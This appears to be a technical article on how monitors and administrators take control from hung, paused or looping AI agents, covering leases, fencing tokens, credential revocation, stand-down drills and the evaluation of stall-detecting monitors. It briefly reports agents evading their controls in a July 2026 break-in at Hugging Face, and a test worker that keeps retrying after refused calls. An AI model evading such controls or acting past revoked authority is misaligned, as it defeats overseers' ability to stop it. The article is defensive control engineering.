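With F = 1, W = 9 and R = 8, the threshold rises from 10% to 50%. If R is as large as W, no amount of evidence justifies that takeover, and the monitor needs a different way to take over.

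The clearest example is an aircraft in flight, where switching off the controls would be far worse than leaving them alone. An aircraft on autopilot may fly safely for hours with nobody responding. SKYbrary notes that military aircraft can intercept such a flight and inspect it visually, but they can't land it. A useful takeover keeps the aircraft flying, as Autoland does. The aircraft's safe state, the condition a system is put into when its controller can no longer be trusted to act, is on the ground at an airport.

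The safe state for a car is a standstill, and Regulation 157 requires the car to stop where this reduces risk most under the circumstances. That may be the hard shoulder if the car can change lanes during the manoeuvre, and otherwise it is the current lane. The regulation also forbids the car to stop during the transition demand unless the situation requires it, with an exception for warning jolts at low speed. This is sensible because the driver may still take over at that stage, and a stationary car on a motorway endangers the traffic behind it.

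In software, the danger of interrupting an agent can change from one step to the next. If an agent moves money by debiting one account and then crediting another in a separate transaction, a takeover between the two leaves the money missing from both accounts. The designer should decide in advance, for each step, whether the replacement finishes the work, reverses it or leaves it alone. The monitor can then use a higher threshold during the few seconds when an interruption would do the most damage, or wait until those seconds have passed if there is time.

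The database agent's corrections are safe to interrupt between batches, but ending its session leaves the backup paused. The takeover has to include restarting the backup, and the time this takes has to count towards the transfer time.

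## How can control be taken from an agent that may wake up?

An unresponsive agent may be paused rather than dead, so a monitor can take control safely only if nothing the old agent does later has any effect. Suppose agents A and B both maintain a company's price list, a single file in shared storage. To change it, an agent takes a lock from a lock service, reads the file, edits its copy and writes the whole copy back.

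| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | A takes the lock and reads the file |
| 12:00:05 | A's machine pauses |
| 12:01:00 | The monitor has had no answer from A and gives the lock to B |
| 12:01:10 | B reads the file, changes 30 prices and writes it back |
| 12:02:00 | A resumes and writes its own copy, which still has the old prices |

B's 30 changes are gone, although the lock service never recorded more than one holder at a time. After the pause, A's program went on to its next instruction as if no time had passed. Kleppmann (2016), analyzing distributed locks, describes the same sequence and reports that HBase, a database, used to have this fault. Many things can cause the pause. Some programming languages stop a program to clear unused memory, occasionally for minutes, and an operator can freeze a process by accident.

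Checking the lock just before writing would not help. A could confirm at 12:00:04 that it holds the lock, pause a second later and still write at 12:02:00. Network delay can also make a write late, even if A never pauses. In an incident at GitHub, the network delayed packets for about 90 seconds, so a request sent by a lock's holder could have arrived after the lock had passed to another holder.

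### Leases and their clocks

With a lease, A's lock expires at a set time unless A renews it, so nobody has to reach A to get the lock back. Gray and Cheriton described leases in 1989 as a way to keep copies of files consistent across a network. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) lists ZooKeeper and Google's lock service Chubby as later examples.

A lease solves the problem of blocking. If A crashes while it holds a 60-second lease, the others wait at most a minute. But A can still write late, because A and the lock service may disagree about when the minute is over. The developers of etcd, a data store that other systems use for locks, point out that a lease depends on the clocks of both the lock service and the client.

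A safety margin helps with small errors. For example, A could stop sending writes after 50 seconds by its own clock, while the lock service waits 70 seconds by its own clock before giving the lock to B. That leaves 20 seconds for clock errors and slow messages combined, but A can easily pause for longer than that between its last check and its write.

Using more lock servers doesn't remove the dependence on clocks. In Redlock, a locking method for the data store Redis, a client holds a lock if it obtains it from a majority of five servers. In one of Kleppmann's examples, the first client obtains the lock from servers 1, 2 and 3. The clock on server 3 then jumps forward, so the lock expires early there, and a second client obtains it from servers 3, 4 and 5, which gives both clients a majority. Redlock's creator published a rebuttal, and Kleppmann granted that it made some good points but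 kept his conclusion.

How much this matters depends on what the lock is for. If the lock only keeps two agents from doing the same calculation, an occasional failure costs a few cents. If it protects the price list, the company needs something stronger than a lease.

### Fencing tokens

Storage can reject a late write from an agent that has lost the lock if every write carries a fencing token. This is a number that the lock service raises each time it grants the lock, so a lower token means an older permission. In Kleppmann's example, the first client has token 33 and the second has 34. Once the storage has processed a write with 34, it rejects any write with 33. This works however long the first client was paused and whatever its clock shows.

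Hazelcast offers a lock that gives each holder a number, but the storage or other outside service must still compare the numbers. They must also rise each time the lock is granted. Redlock gives each lock a random value, which can identify a holder but can't show which of two holders is newer.

A small gap remains because A's write may arrive after B has received token 34 but before the storage has received that number. The highest number on record is then still 33, so the storage accepts the write. If B has already read the file, B will overwrite A's change without having seen it. B should therefore present its token to the storage before it reads anything.

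For the database agent, the company could keep the current token in a row of the database. Each batch's transaction would lock that row against changes, check that the token is still 33, make the corrections and commit. To take over, the administrator ends the agent's session, which releases any lock on the row, and raises the token to 34. If the language model's answer then arrives forty minutes late, the agent can open a new session with its old access token, but its batch fails the check. Because the check and the corrections belong to the same transaction, a pause between them does no harm.

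Fencing tokens protect only the resources that check them. Codemia's tutorial *Split Brain and Fencing Tokens* describes a team that used etcd to choose which of two schedulers could hand out jobs. The choice worked, but the workers accepted jobs without a token. When the active scheduler paused for 40 seconds, its lease ended and the other one began handing out jobs. The workers had no way to refuse jobs from the first scheduler once it woke up. An outside e-mail provider won't check a company's fencing tokens either, so the company would have to send its agents' mail through its own gateway that checks them.

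### Forced power-off

The other approach is to make sure that the old agent can't wake up in the middle of its work. In one version, called STONITH ("shoot the other node in the head"), the surviving machine cuts the power to the suspect one and turns it back on. According to Codemia, this works when the company controls the hardware. Many outside services can't check a fencing token, so Codemia goes too far in saying that tokens work everywhere else.

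Turning off the agent's computer can protect a resource that can't check tokens, such as an old machine controller. However, this also stops everything else on that computer, and the monitor needs confirmation that the power went off. If one network fault cuts the monitor off from both the agent and its power switch, the monitor can't safely start a replacement. If two healthy machines lose contact, each may turn the other off.

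If the machine automatically restarts the agent with the same access token, the company has two agents on the same job. The restarted agent should have to request a new grant before it does anything. Powering off the machine is also of limited use if the agent has handed part of its work to other companies' computers, which the monitor can't switch off.

### Actions that a resource has already accepted

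Leases, fencing tokens and forced power-off don't undo actions that have already been accepted. If A gave an e-mail to the mail provider at 12:00:04, rejecting A's later requests won't recall that e-mail.

Cancelling an agent's run can also leave actions in progress. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) ran small test programs in six widely used AI agent frameworks. In every framework, at least one kind of cancelled run could still produce its effect after the caller had been notified of the cancellation. In three, an effect could also follow a reported timeout. A common reason is that the agent's tool runs on a separate thread, which keeps running after the cancelled run stops waiting for it. The tests show that these late effects can happen but don't measure how often they do.

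Whoever takes over needs a record of which requests the old agent's targets accepted. This record should come from the targets, because the agent may have stopped after sending a request but before recording it.

### Amazon's outage of October 2025

A slow program that resumed with old instructions caused a well-documented recent failure of this kind. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how Amazon's cloud business lost the network addresses in its Northern Virginia region for DynamoDB, a database service that many of its other services depend on.

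AWS uses two programs to manage these addresses. A Planner regularly produces a new plan listing the machines that should receive traffic. Three independent Enactors, in different locations, each pick up the latest plan and apply it to one address record after another. Before an Enactor starts, it checks once that its plan is newer than the last one applied.

On the night of 19 October, one Enactor passed this check and then ran into unusually long delays, so it had to retry several records. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere. The second Enactor then started a clean-up that deletes plans much older than its own. At about the same moment, the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main record and overwrote the new plan with its old one. Its earlier check had been correct but was now out of date. The clean-up then deleted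 that old plan, which removed every address from the record. The deletion also prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so people had to repair the system by hand.

Connections began to fail at 11:48 p.m. Engineers identified the cause 50 minutes later and restored all the addresses by 2:25 a.m. AWS has promised to fix the fault and add protections against incorrect plans, but doesn't name the protections in its summary. Existing safeguards would apply to the steps roughly as follows.

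| What happened | What would have blocked it |
|---|---|
| The slow Enactor relied on a check it had made much earlier | A fresh check before each record would have helped, but a delay after the check could still defeat it |
| The old plan overwrote the new one | A fencing check on the record, as part of the write, that rejects a lower plan number |
| The clean-up deleted a plan in use | A check, in the same step as the deletion, that no record uses the plan |
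| The record ended up with no addresses | A rule that rejects an empty record |
| No Enactor could apply another plan | A recovery routine that can write a complete plan without the previous one |

The fencing check is the best of these because it acts earliest and doesn't depend on how slow the Enactor is. A lease alone might have failed, since the Enactor could have checked its lease before the delay. Power-off would have worked only if somebody had first decided that the Enactor had failed, when it was just slow. AWS already made each update as a single transaction, which stopped two Enactors from mixing their plans in one record but couldn't stop one from applying a complete, consistent plan that was out of date.

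Leases can also fail together, as they did that same night. AWS keeps a lease for each physical server that runs customers' virtual machines and renews it with a check every few minutes. That check depended on DynamoDB, so the leases gradually expired although nothing was wrong with the servers. When DynamoDB came back, AWS had so many leases to set up that attempts timed out before finishing and went back into the queue. Engineers limited the incoming work and restarted some of the managing machines at 4:14 a.m., and all the servers had leases again at 5:28, three hours after the database recovered.

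A server that lost its lease could not accept new virtual machines, but those already running on it were left alone, which limited the damage. A company that gives its agents leases should, where it can, also let a lost lease block new work without interrupting work already running. It should also test whether its lease service can renew every lease at once, because it will have to do so after an outage.

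### An AI worker that discovers it has lost its lease

An extension for TYPO3, an open-source system for managing websites, runs AI agents in the background. Netresearch's *ADR-104* (July 2026), a record of a design decision, explains how the extension's workers, the processes that take agents' jobs from a queue, use leases. Previously, if somebody restarted the machine during a job, the job stayed marked as running forever and no other worker could take it.

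The worker now renews its lease at every step of the agent's work, using a database command that changes the job's row only if the job is still running and still belongs to that worker. If the command changes no row, the worker has lost the job and stops without recording a result, because the job may already have a new owner. The worker adds each step to the job's log only after a successful renewal, so that it can't mix its entries with the new owner's.

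A separate program, the reaper, looks for jobs with expired leases and returns them to the queue. It checks the expiry time again inside the command that takes the job away, so a slow worker that renews its lease just after the reaper has found it expired keeps the job. A job can go back to the queue three times in total, counting both expired leases and temporary failures, and then counts as failed. Without this limit, a job that hangs every worker could be retried forever.

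This design has two advantages over the background heartbeat in the database example. The loop that does the work also sends the renewal, so a worker stuck in a call to a language model can't renew. Each side also makes its check and its change in a single command, which the slow Enactor at AWS did not do.

The lease protects the job's record but not necessarily anything outside it. Suppose a worker hangs in the middle of a step, loses its job, then wakes up and finishes the step by sending a customer an e-mail. It detects the loss only at its next renewal, after the e-mail has gone. To prevent this, the worker would have to send the e-mail request with a fencing token to a gateway that checks the token. The lease must also be longer than the slowest legitimate step, or healthy workers will lose their jobs during long model calls. Netresearch's record describes the design and the reasons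 for it but gives no performance measurements.

### Credentials that depend on a parent's heartbeat

An agent may also start other agents and give them credentials. If an administrator stops the parent, its children can continue until their own credentials expire, which may take an hour. Deochake proposes tying the children's credentials to a heartbeat, a short message that the parent regularly signs with a secret key. A child must attach a recent heartbeat whenever it proves its identity to a service, and the service checks the heartbeat's signature and age. The service needs only its own clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key, so the check works even if the service loses its connection to the company's login system.

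When the parent stops, its children lose access within a limited time:

remaining time ≤ maximum heartbeat age + heartbeat interval + clock error

The recommended settings are a maximum age of 30 seconds and an interval of 10 seconds. Services count time in 10-second periods and accept heartbeats from the current period or the three before it. If the parent signs a heartbeat at 12:00:00 and stops a second later, the children can use that heartbeat until 12:00:40. A service whose clock is a second slow would accept it until 12:00:41.

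The limit holds only if the clock error stays small, services have obtained the parent's public key in advance, and nobody steals the parent's secret key. Deochake recommends keeping the secret key in secure hardware, because a thief could use it to produce valid heartbeats indefinitely. The scheme also has to cover every service the children use. A database that checks credentials only when a session opens would let an existing session continue and keep its locks.

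In tests with the recommended settings, the longest remaining access was 39.2 seconds, just inside the 40-second limit. With a shorter interval, a grandchild agent kept access for 8.16 seconds against a stated limit of 8. Deochake counts this as a pass without explaining the difference, which is small enough to come from measurement delays. In another test, five workers driven by a language model made 175 tool calls in about 45 seconds after their parent had stopped, and their ordinary tokens would have let them continue for most of an hour. With heartbeat-bound credentials, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that. One worker was told to ignore authentication errors and kept trying, but the services refused all ten of its calls.

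Healthy agents also lose access when heartbeats don't reach them. In a simulation that lost 10% of heartbeats independently, services wrongly refused 0.15% of requests. That is low, but about 15 times the rate Deochake calculated for four consecutive losses. Failures that affect many heartbeats do more damage. In another simulation, agents passed heartbeats on to three randomly chosen neighbours, and about 11% of the agents were in groups that no heartbeat ever reached. Passing them on to five neighbours solved this. The parent can hand out heartbeats in advance, but a child with five minutes' supply can then act for about five minutes after the parent has stopped.

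A valid heartbeat proves that the parent was running when it signed it, but is no evidence that the child is making progress. If the database agent were a child and hung on its model call, a healthy parent would keep the agent's credential valid all day. The parent could also hang while one of its background routines kept signing heartbeats for children that nobody supervises any more.

A parent can cut off a single child by no longer sending it heartbeats while still sending them to the others. But the signed message contains the parent's public key and the period, and nothing that identifies the child, so the excluded agent could use a sibling's copy. The method in which neighbours relay heartbeats might deliver a copy automatically. Naming the child in each heartbeat would prevent this, and the parent could then issue the heartbeat only after that child had completed a step.

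### Limits on time and limits on actions

The five workers made about four calls a second with both kinds of credential. The heartbeat scheme shortened the time they had, and the number of calls fell in proportion. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, turns this into a general rule:

unauthorised actions ≤ speed of the agent × lifetime of the credential

During a 60-second lease, a person who makes one request a second can make 60 requests, while an agent that makes 100 a second can make 6,000. Parakhin therefore proposes a credential that expires after a fixed number of operations, such as 50, after which the agent must ask for a new one. In a simulation, agents with a 60-second lease made 6,000 unauthorised requests after their access was withdrawn, compared with 50 for agents limited to 50 operations. These figures follow directly from the request rate and the limits, so the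 simulation illustrates the argument more than it tests it.

A limit on operations suits a fast agent that is out of control, but it does little about a hung one. An agent that performs no operations never uses up its allowance, so its credential would still work if it woke up a week later. The database agent should have both an operation limit and a time limit, such as a credential that expires after five batches or ten minutes, whichever comes first. If it woke up after forty minutes, it would have to request a new credential, and the issuer could refuse.

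Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, suggest that an agent should permanently hold only a small baseline of permissions and lease anything beyond it. The idea is untested, but an agent whose lease expired would fall back to its baseline instead of losing all access. They also note that an agent keeps information it has read even after it loses permission to read it. An agent that wakes up and receives a new lease should therefore read the current data before it acts.

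### When has delegated work stopped?

An expired credential doesn't stop work that another system has already accepted. Suppose an agent puts a refund in a payment provider's queue and its credential expires a minute later. The provider may pay the refund without checking the credential again.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, a paper from September 2026, define the point at which such work has ceased. They start from the original grant of permission, from which the agent and everything it has delegated derive their authority. After somebody withdraws that grant, it is quiescent, meaning that it can have no new effects, once four conditions hold:

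- Every system in which the grant could have an effect has installed a fence that rejects new actions under it.
- Every relevant action that a system accepted before installing its fence has a receipt and can't lead to further actions.
- Every delegated task, credential, timer and queued job under the grant has ended or has moved to another grant that is valid on its own.
- Every message between systems has a known outcome, such as acceptance or rejection.

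The last condition covers an easily missed case, a message still in transit. One provider reports that its outgoing queue is empty and then sends a message to another, which reports that its incoming queue is empty before the message arrives. Both reports are true when made, but the message is still on its way. Zhu and Wang therefore give each message its own identity and require an outcome for each.

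The third condition protects work that has a second justification. If two departments have each authorised the same agent, withdrawing one department's grant shouldn't stop the other's work. The agent has to switch explicitly to the remaining grant, and it can do so only for the same operation. If the work needed both departments' approval, it can't continue.

A check can return quiescent, not quiescent or indeterminate. It returns indeterminate when evidence is missing, such as when a provider can't report what it has accepted. A timeout can't show that a silent provider has nothing left to do, so waiting longer never turns an indeterminate result into a quiescent one. This rule is stricter than most administrators would like.

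Zhu and Wang also tested which measure stops a late action. A worker process scheduled an action, received and acknowledged a cancellation, and then attempted the action anyway. The target accepted the action in two runs with cancellation alone and in one run where the controller had withdrawn the grant but installed no fence. It rejected the action in two runs with both the withdrawal and a fence, and the fence still held after a restart. The tests ran on a local system that contacted no outside provider. The results support the case for fencing at the target, but they don't show that real providers can supply the receipts that the definition requires.

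Some processes may still be running at quiescence, and it doesn't reverse what the systems accepted earlier. The refund may still arrive, but it would have a receipt, so the company could ask for the money back.

### Commands still in force

A fence rejects an agent's new commands but leaves its earlier ones in force, such as the database agent's pause on the backup. Someone has to decide what should happen to each kind of command when the agent that gave it no longer has control.

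Some exchanges offer cancel-on-disconnect, which lets trading firms choose in advance to have their open orders canceled if the connection to their trading program fails. The exchange has its own list of the orders, so it can cancel them without the program's help. It does not reverse completed trades.

The arrangement has weaknesses that matter for other agents too. A hung trading program may keep its connection open, so nothing triggers the cancellation. A countdown that the program's decision loop has to renew would catch this. Cancelling everything can also do harm. A firm that owns shares may have a standing order to sell them if the price drops, and cancelling that order removes its protection while the program is down. A brief network fault would also cancel the protective orders of a program that is working properly.

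Commands that expire avoid much of this trouble. If the database agent could pause the backup for only 15 minutes at a time, the backup program would resume by itself once the agent stopped renewing the pause. The administrator wouldn't have to know about the pause. This works because running the backup is a safe default. A valve in a chemical plant may not have one, since open and closed may both be dangerous, depending on the state of the process. The replacement controller therefore has to take over the current setting and adjust it from there.

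### Stand-down drills

An organisation can test its ways of taking control from an agent before it needs them. *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, an opinion piece in Homeland Security News Wire, calls for a stand-down drill, in which an organisation tells an agent to stop and then checks that the agent has stopped all activity and can no longer reach any systems. The piece argues that agents should get no access until they pass the drill, and that agents which work as a team must be tested as a team.

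Its main example is the July 2026 attack in which about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Those agents were functioning and evaded their controls, so the case is about disobedience. But testing agents as a team is just as important for unresponsive ones, because a hung agent may have passed credentials or jobs to others that are still running.

For an agent that may wake up, the drill also has to include the awakening. With the database agent, it could go like this:

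1. Engineers start a test copy of the agent on a copy of the database. It pauses the test backup, passes one lookup to a second agent and begins a batch.
2. They freeze the agent's process just before it commits the batch, and the monitor carries out the takeover.
3. A replacement agent completes the same batch.
4. The engineers let the old agent continue.
5. They check the records of the database, the credential issuer and the backup program, and ignore the agent's own dashboard.

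By the end of the drill, the database should have rejected the old agent's batch, the issuer should have refused that agent a new credential, the second agent should have lost its access within the stated time, and the backup should be running. The engineers have to keep watching for longer than the longest credential or timer lasts. If an access token is valid for an hour, a ten-minute drill could miss a late use of it.

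They should also repeat the drill, freezing the agent at other moments. If the agent stops just after a commit but before it reports the batch as finished, the replacement must notice that the database has already accepted the corrections and not repeat them. Each drill needs a comparison run without the fence, in which the late write should succeed. If the write fails there too, something else blocked it, and the drill hasn't tested the fence.

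## How well can monitors detect stalled AI agents?

A monitor can detect a hung AI agent by setting a time limit between completed steps. It is much less clear how often this catches a hang or interrupts a healthy agent, because two recent studies of agent monitors measured loops and faulty content rather than calls that never return.

Language-model agents are harder to judge than an oven controller because their normal behaviour varies more. A model call can take two seconds or several minutes. An agent may legitimately wait all weekend for a person's approval. It may also get a valid answer to every request and still make no progress, like the agent that keeps receiving the same rejected postcode.

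A monitor that restarts a stalled program too soon can make a brief delay worse. LiteLLM is a gateway that passes requests from programs to language models. According to LiteLLM's *Incident Report*, when a customer's database briefly stopped responding, the attempt to reconnect blocked the gateway's main loop. The gateway failed its health checks, so the hosting platform killed and restarted it, although it only needed to wait and reconnect. The health checks correctly detected that the gateway was unresponsive, but restarting it was the wrong response because the fault lay in the database.

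### A running process with a hung call

In OpenClaw's lock fault, by contrast, the check for abandoned locks could never flag the lock, because the gateway that held it was still running.

The first repair, which closes issue 18060 in OpenClaw's repository, made other changes besides adding the timer that frees old locks. At start-up, the gateway now deletes lock files whose owner has died or that are more than 30 minutes old. A diagnostic command lists each lock with its age and owner. If a model call returns an error, OpenClaw also records it in the session's transcript. These changes help after a restart or a reported error, but if a call hangs while the gateway keeps running, only the timer frees the lock within minutes. The earlier code appears to have let another process discard a lock after 30 minutes. Until then, each attempt to get the lock failed after ten seconds.

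The timer's five-minute limit was too short for some healthy runs, so OpenClaw replaced it with the run's own time limit plus two minutes, with a minimum of five minutes. A run with a ten-minute limit can now hold its lock for 12 minutes. Because the timer checks once a minute, a run that hangs at the start could hold the lock for almost 13 minutes. For a run with no time limit, the timer waits almost 25 days, so it offers hardly any protection.

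A limit on silence within the call can be much shorter. Language models usually send their answers in small pieces. *Openclaw Long Task Stability*, a set of third-party notes on OpenClaw's code, describes a timeout that aborts a call if no new piece arrives for a set time. This ends hung calls but lets long answers continue as long as pieces keep arriving. The limit still has to allow for a model that thinks for minutes before it sends anything. According to the notes, if a timeout occurs while OpenClaw is shortening a long conversation to fit the model's memory, OpenClaw tries again and doesn't count the run as failed.

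### The Agent Status Protocol

The draft protocol by Gosmar and colleagues, dated October 2026, would give agents of all kinds one way to report their condition to a status server, which would pass it on to dashboards and other programs. No standards body has endorsed the proposal. The draft reports no test of its rules, but it suggests a first experiment using two or three agents, with a deliberately delayed response and an interruption in the reports.

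Its basic rule is that the server marks an agent as unreachable after 2.5 heartbeat intervals without a message from it. Each agent declares its own interval, between 1 and 300 seconds. Messages about the agent from other programs don't count. An operator may change the 2.5 multiplier, but not to less than 2. The server should keep showing an unreachable agent's last known task and label it as stale.

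The draft recommends that agents send heartbeats from their main work loop, so the heartbeats stop whenever a call blocks that loop. This helps detect hung calls, but heartbeats also stop during calls that are working normally. Since the draft requires at least one heartbeat per interval, an agent whose model calls can block the loop for two minutes has to declare an interval of at least 120 seconds. The server then reacts only after five minutes of silence.

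Many agents can do other work while they wait for an answer, so even heartbeats sent from the main loop continue during the wait. OpenClaw's gateway can do this because the timer that frees its locks runs in the same process as the hung call. To detect a stall in such an agent, the monitor depends on the progress counter that the agent includes in every heartbeat. If the agent has a task under way and the counter hasn't risen within a time limit the agent declared in advance, the server marks the agent as stalled. The server removes the mark when a heartbeat arrives with a higher number.

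The counter has two weaknesses. First, it covers the whole agent rather than each task, so a gateway with one hung session and five busy ones would keep raising it. An agent may declare a maximum duration for a task, which would catch the hung session, but only after the longest time the task could legitimately take. Second, the draft's examples of steps include model calls and tool calls (requests to other programs), so an agent that kept asking for the same postcode would keep raising the counter.

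The draft's exemption for declared waits also covers an agent waiting for another agent's result. Two agents that have each handed work to the other could therefore wait forever without the server marking either as stalled.

If an agent goes silent, the server may also request a health page from it. A successful response changes the reason shown to observers but doesn't restore the agent's status. According to the draft, such a response points to a fault in the reporting rather than in the agent. This can be misleading because a hung agent may still serve its health page.

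Other programs can report what they observe. A supervisor that runs the agent's process can mark the agent as crashed, which overrides the agent's last report. A caller that gets no answer can report that too, but the server only displays this beside the agent's report that it is healthy. Gosmar and colleagues leave open whether matching reports from several callers should be able to change the agent's status. The experiments with Panorama, which combined callers' reports by majority vote, suggest that they should, as long as the callers don't share a fault.

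Only the silence rule is mandatory. A server could follow the draft without using progress checks, probes or outside reports, but it would then show the hung database agent as healthy while the background heartbeats continued.

### Loop limits in agent frameworks

Developers usually build agents with a framework, a software library that runs the cycle of model calls and actions. Some frameworks can stop a loop. Khan and Khan (2026), in *The Cognitive Companion*, compare three:

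- LangGraph stops a run after a set number of steps, 25 by default.
- AutoGen lets developers combine limits on messages and tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, with simple pattern matching.
- OpenHands has a detector with fixed rules for five patterns of stagnation.

The references for this comparison date from 2023 and 2024, so current versions may differ.

If each batch took one step, LangGraph's default step limit would end the database agent's healthy job after 25 of its 40 batches. A limit of 200 steps would let the job finish, but would also let a loop repeat the same request up to 200 times. Rules that detect repetition, as in OpenHands, can catch a loop much sooner, but they may miss an agent that words its request differently each time.

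A limit on steps, messages or tokens can't end a hung call, because none of these counts rises while the agent waits. The framework also needs a time limit.

### A monitor that learns from healthy runs

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested whether a lightweight monitor can detect a failing run before it ends. The monitor learns only from healthy runs, so it needs no labelled examples of failure. After each step, it receives 43 numbers that describe the step's text, the model's uncertainty about the words it generated, and the action, including which tool the agent called and whether the tool returned an error.

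A small neural network predicts the numbers for the next step. The monitor then measures how unusual the prediction error is, which Dubey calls surprise, and adds it up over time:

score = max(0, previous score + surprise − allowance)

Suppose the allowance is 0.5 and the alarm threshold is 4.5. One very unusual step with a surprise of 3 raises the score to 2.5, and ordinary steps then lower it. Five mildly unusual steps in a row, each with a surprise of 1.5, raise it to 5 and set off the alarm. The monitor can therefore catch a gradual change that no single step would reveal. It keeps separate scores for text, uncertainty and actions, and uses the highest. Dubey sets the threshold so that about 5% of healthy runs in a validation set exceed it.

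The data cover 2,823 runs in 25 datasets, from three frameworks and four language models. The paper is inconsistent about how many of these runs had live agents using real tools, giving all of them in one passage and only 770 in another. The following rates come from nine collections of runs with real tools. Not every collection contains every type of failure.

| Failure | Share detected, lowest to highest collection | Relation to a stall |
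|---|---|---|
| Looping | 48–100% | The closest, though the agent stays active |
| A cascade of tool errors | 17–100% | May stop progress, but calls still return |
| Drifting from the goal | 66–86% in four of five collections | The agent works on the wrong thing |
| Wrong document retrieved | 0–20% | Faulty content |
| Malformed data | 5–50% | Faulty content |
| Hung call | Not tested | A true stall |

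The monitor couldn't have detected a hung call, because it calculates a new score only when a step ends. Each step's duration was originally one of the 43 numbers, but the released version leaves it out because it varies from machine to machine.

Dubey also examined 30 runs without deliberate faults, of which 11 failed. Seven of the failed runs ended without an answer. A five-line check of the last step found all seven with no false alarms. Such a check works only after a run has ended, so it can't find an agent that is still waiting.

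The paper measures delay in steps rather than seconds. In its example runs, the alarm comes one step after the fault begins. Even a few steps can be too long, since 61% of the 771 failed runs in an outside collection ended within three steps of the first fault. The monitor detected only 4.8% of these failures with a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, about as well as random alarms at that rate. It was better at ranking the runs by risk, which suggests that the threshold didn't suit the new data.

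The false alarm rate also depended on the setting. In one comparison, the monitor flagged 11 of 63 healthy runs, or 17%. When Dubey moved it to a different language model without recalibrating it, it flagged 75% of healthy runs and could barely distinguish them from failures. Recalibration restored most of its accuracy. A company that changes its agent's model would therefore have to collect new healthy runs and recalibrate the monitor before trusting its alarms.

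Suppose 1% of runs get stuck in a loop, and the monitor catches 80% of those but also flags 17% of healthy runs. In 10,000 runs, it would flag 80 looping runs and 1,683 healthy ones, so fewer than 5% of its alarms would be real. If the false-alarm rate were the intended 5%, about 14% of alarms would be real. Under the illustrative losses used earlier for the takeover threshold, both percentages are high enough to justify restricting the agent but too low to justify removing its control.

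Detecting a loop doesn't fix it. Dubey's system can return a run to an earlier point and try again. This fixed four of five runs that had drifted from their goal, but not loops caused by a broken tool, because the tool gave the same result on every attempt. Ending the run early was more useful. With a limit on repetition, all five looping test runs stopped after ten steps instead of 30.

### A second opinion from the model

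Khan and Khan tried two other designs on Gemma 4 E4B, a small language model. In the first, the same model reviews the agent's last three steps every two steps and classifies the agent as on track, looping, drifting or stuck. If it finds a problem, it adds advice to the agent's instructions. This took about 11% of the running time. In the second, a simple classifier reads numbers from inside the model as it writes, which added no measurable time.

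The first design helped with the liar paradox, a puzzle that invites circular reasoning. In one session, the overlap in vocabulary between successive steps fell from 37% to 18%. The classifier's best score was 0.84, meaning it would rank a degraded step above a healthy one 84% of the time. But it was trained on only 35 examples, ten of them degraded, and the first design had supplied the labels. Each example had 2,560 numbers, so the classifier could fit all 35 perfectly without finding a pattern that holds for new data. A second round of data collection produced only three degraded examples, too few to calculate the score.

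Khan and Khan's results for the first design don't support their conclusion that such monitors help most with tasks that invite loops and may harm structured tasks, such as choosing a database. That design's effects on the two loop-prone tasks were +0.71 and −0.82 standard deviations, which average about −0.06, but their summary gives +0.37. The effects on the two structured tasks average −0.03, but the summary gives −0.29. Each task had only three runs per design, so even the correct averages could be due to chance.

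The study reports no false-alarm rate or detection delay. Its "stuck" state describes an agent that keeps writing without making progress. Both designs wait for the agent to finish two steps before each check, so a hung call would stop the monitor along with the agent.

### Fifty-one hours without pictures

A monitor outside the agent doesn't have this problem. *Big Brains, Tiny Board* (Sadler, Graham and Worley, 2026) describes Pupavision, a small computer with a camera that photographs fruit-fly pupae in an incubator every ten minutes. An AI coding agent on the same computer checks and repairs the software. During development, a simple program took the pictures through a live video service. Unrelated work on a dashboard stopped that service, nothing restarted it, and the project lost about 300 pictures over 51 hours before anyone noticed.

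The program that stopped was an ordinary capture loop with nothing supervising it, not the AI agent. But the case shows why an agent shouldn't be the only monitor of the system it runs on. The agent can also stop or lose its connection, and then it can't report the problem.

Sadler and colleagues responded by making the capture program a separate service that the operating system restarts after a crash. They also added a check for stalled capture and an outside service that messages the researcher's phone when regular check-ins stop. Under the draft protocol's 2.5-interval rule, a check-in after each picture would have revealed the loss within 25 minutes.

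The new version ran for 26 days and stored about 3,580 pictures, roughly 96% of the number expected from 26 full days. Capture continued while the AI agent was logged out for eleven of those days. This is good evidence for keeping essential work independent of the agent, but weaker evidence for the outside heartbeat, because Sadler and colleagues don't report a failure that it caught.

### A monitoring policy for the database agent

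The policy below assumes that the database agent already works in batches, holds no lock during a model call and allows each call two minutes. It covers cases where these measures fail, and uses the progress table, test jobs and illustrative limits from the earlier examples.

| State | Signal | Limit | Response | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashed | No heartbeats and no new batches | 35 seconds to warn, three minutes to act | Remove control, restart the backup, then start a replacement | Network measurements support the use of heartbeats; the limits are judgement |
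| Hung | Heartbeats continue, but no batch commits | Three minutes, then two failed tests | Restrict the agent after the first failure and remove control after the second | Real faults support the signal; the limits are judgement |
| Looping | Model calls continue, but the number of addresses left doesn't fall | Three identical rejected answers, or three minutes without a batch | Set the address aside for a person; end the run if this keeps happening | Experiments show that monitors can often detect loops; this rule is judgement |
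| Very slow | No batch for three minutes, but the agent passes a test | Ten minutes between tests | Leave the agent in control and tell the administrator | Judgement |
| Cut off from the monitor | No heartbeats, but new batches keep arriving | 35 seconds | Repair the connection and don't start a replacement | Judgement, supported by known faults |
| Repeating old output | Messages arrive, but the test's random code doesn't | One minute | Treat the agent as hung | Judgement |
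| Waiting for approval | An open request in the approval system and no lock held | Four hours | Remind the person who has to approve | Judgement |

A suspected hang needs two tests because slow batches are much more common than hung ones. Suppose one healthy batch in 1,000 takes more than three minutes, and one job in 500 hangs. If each job has 40 batches, a three-minute alarm would go off falsely in about 3.9% of jobs and correctly in 0.2%, so only about one alarm in 20 would be real.

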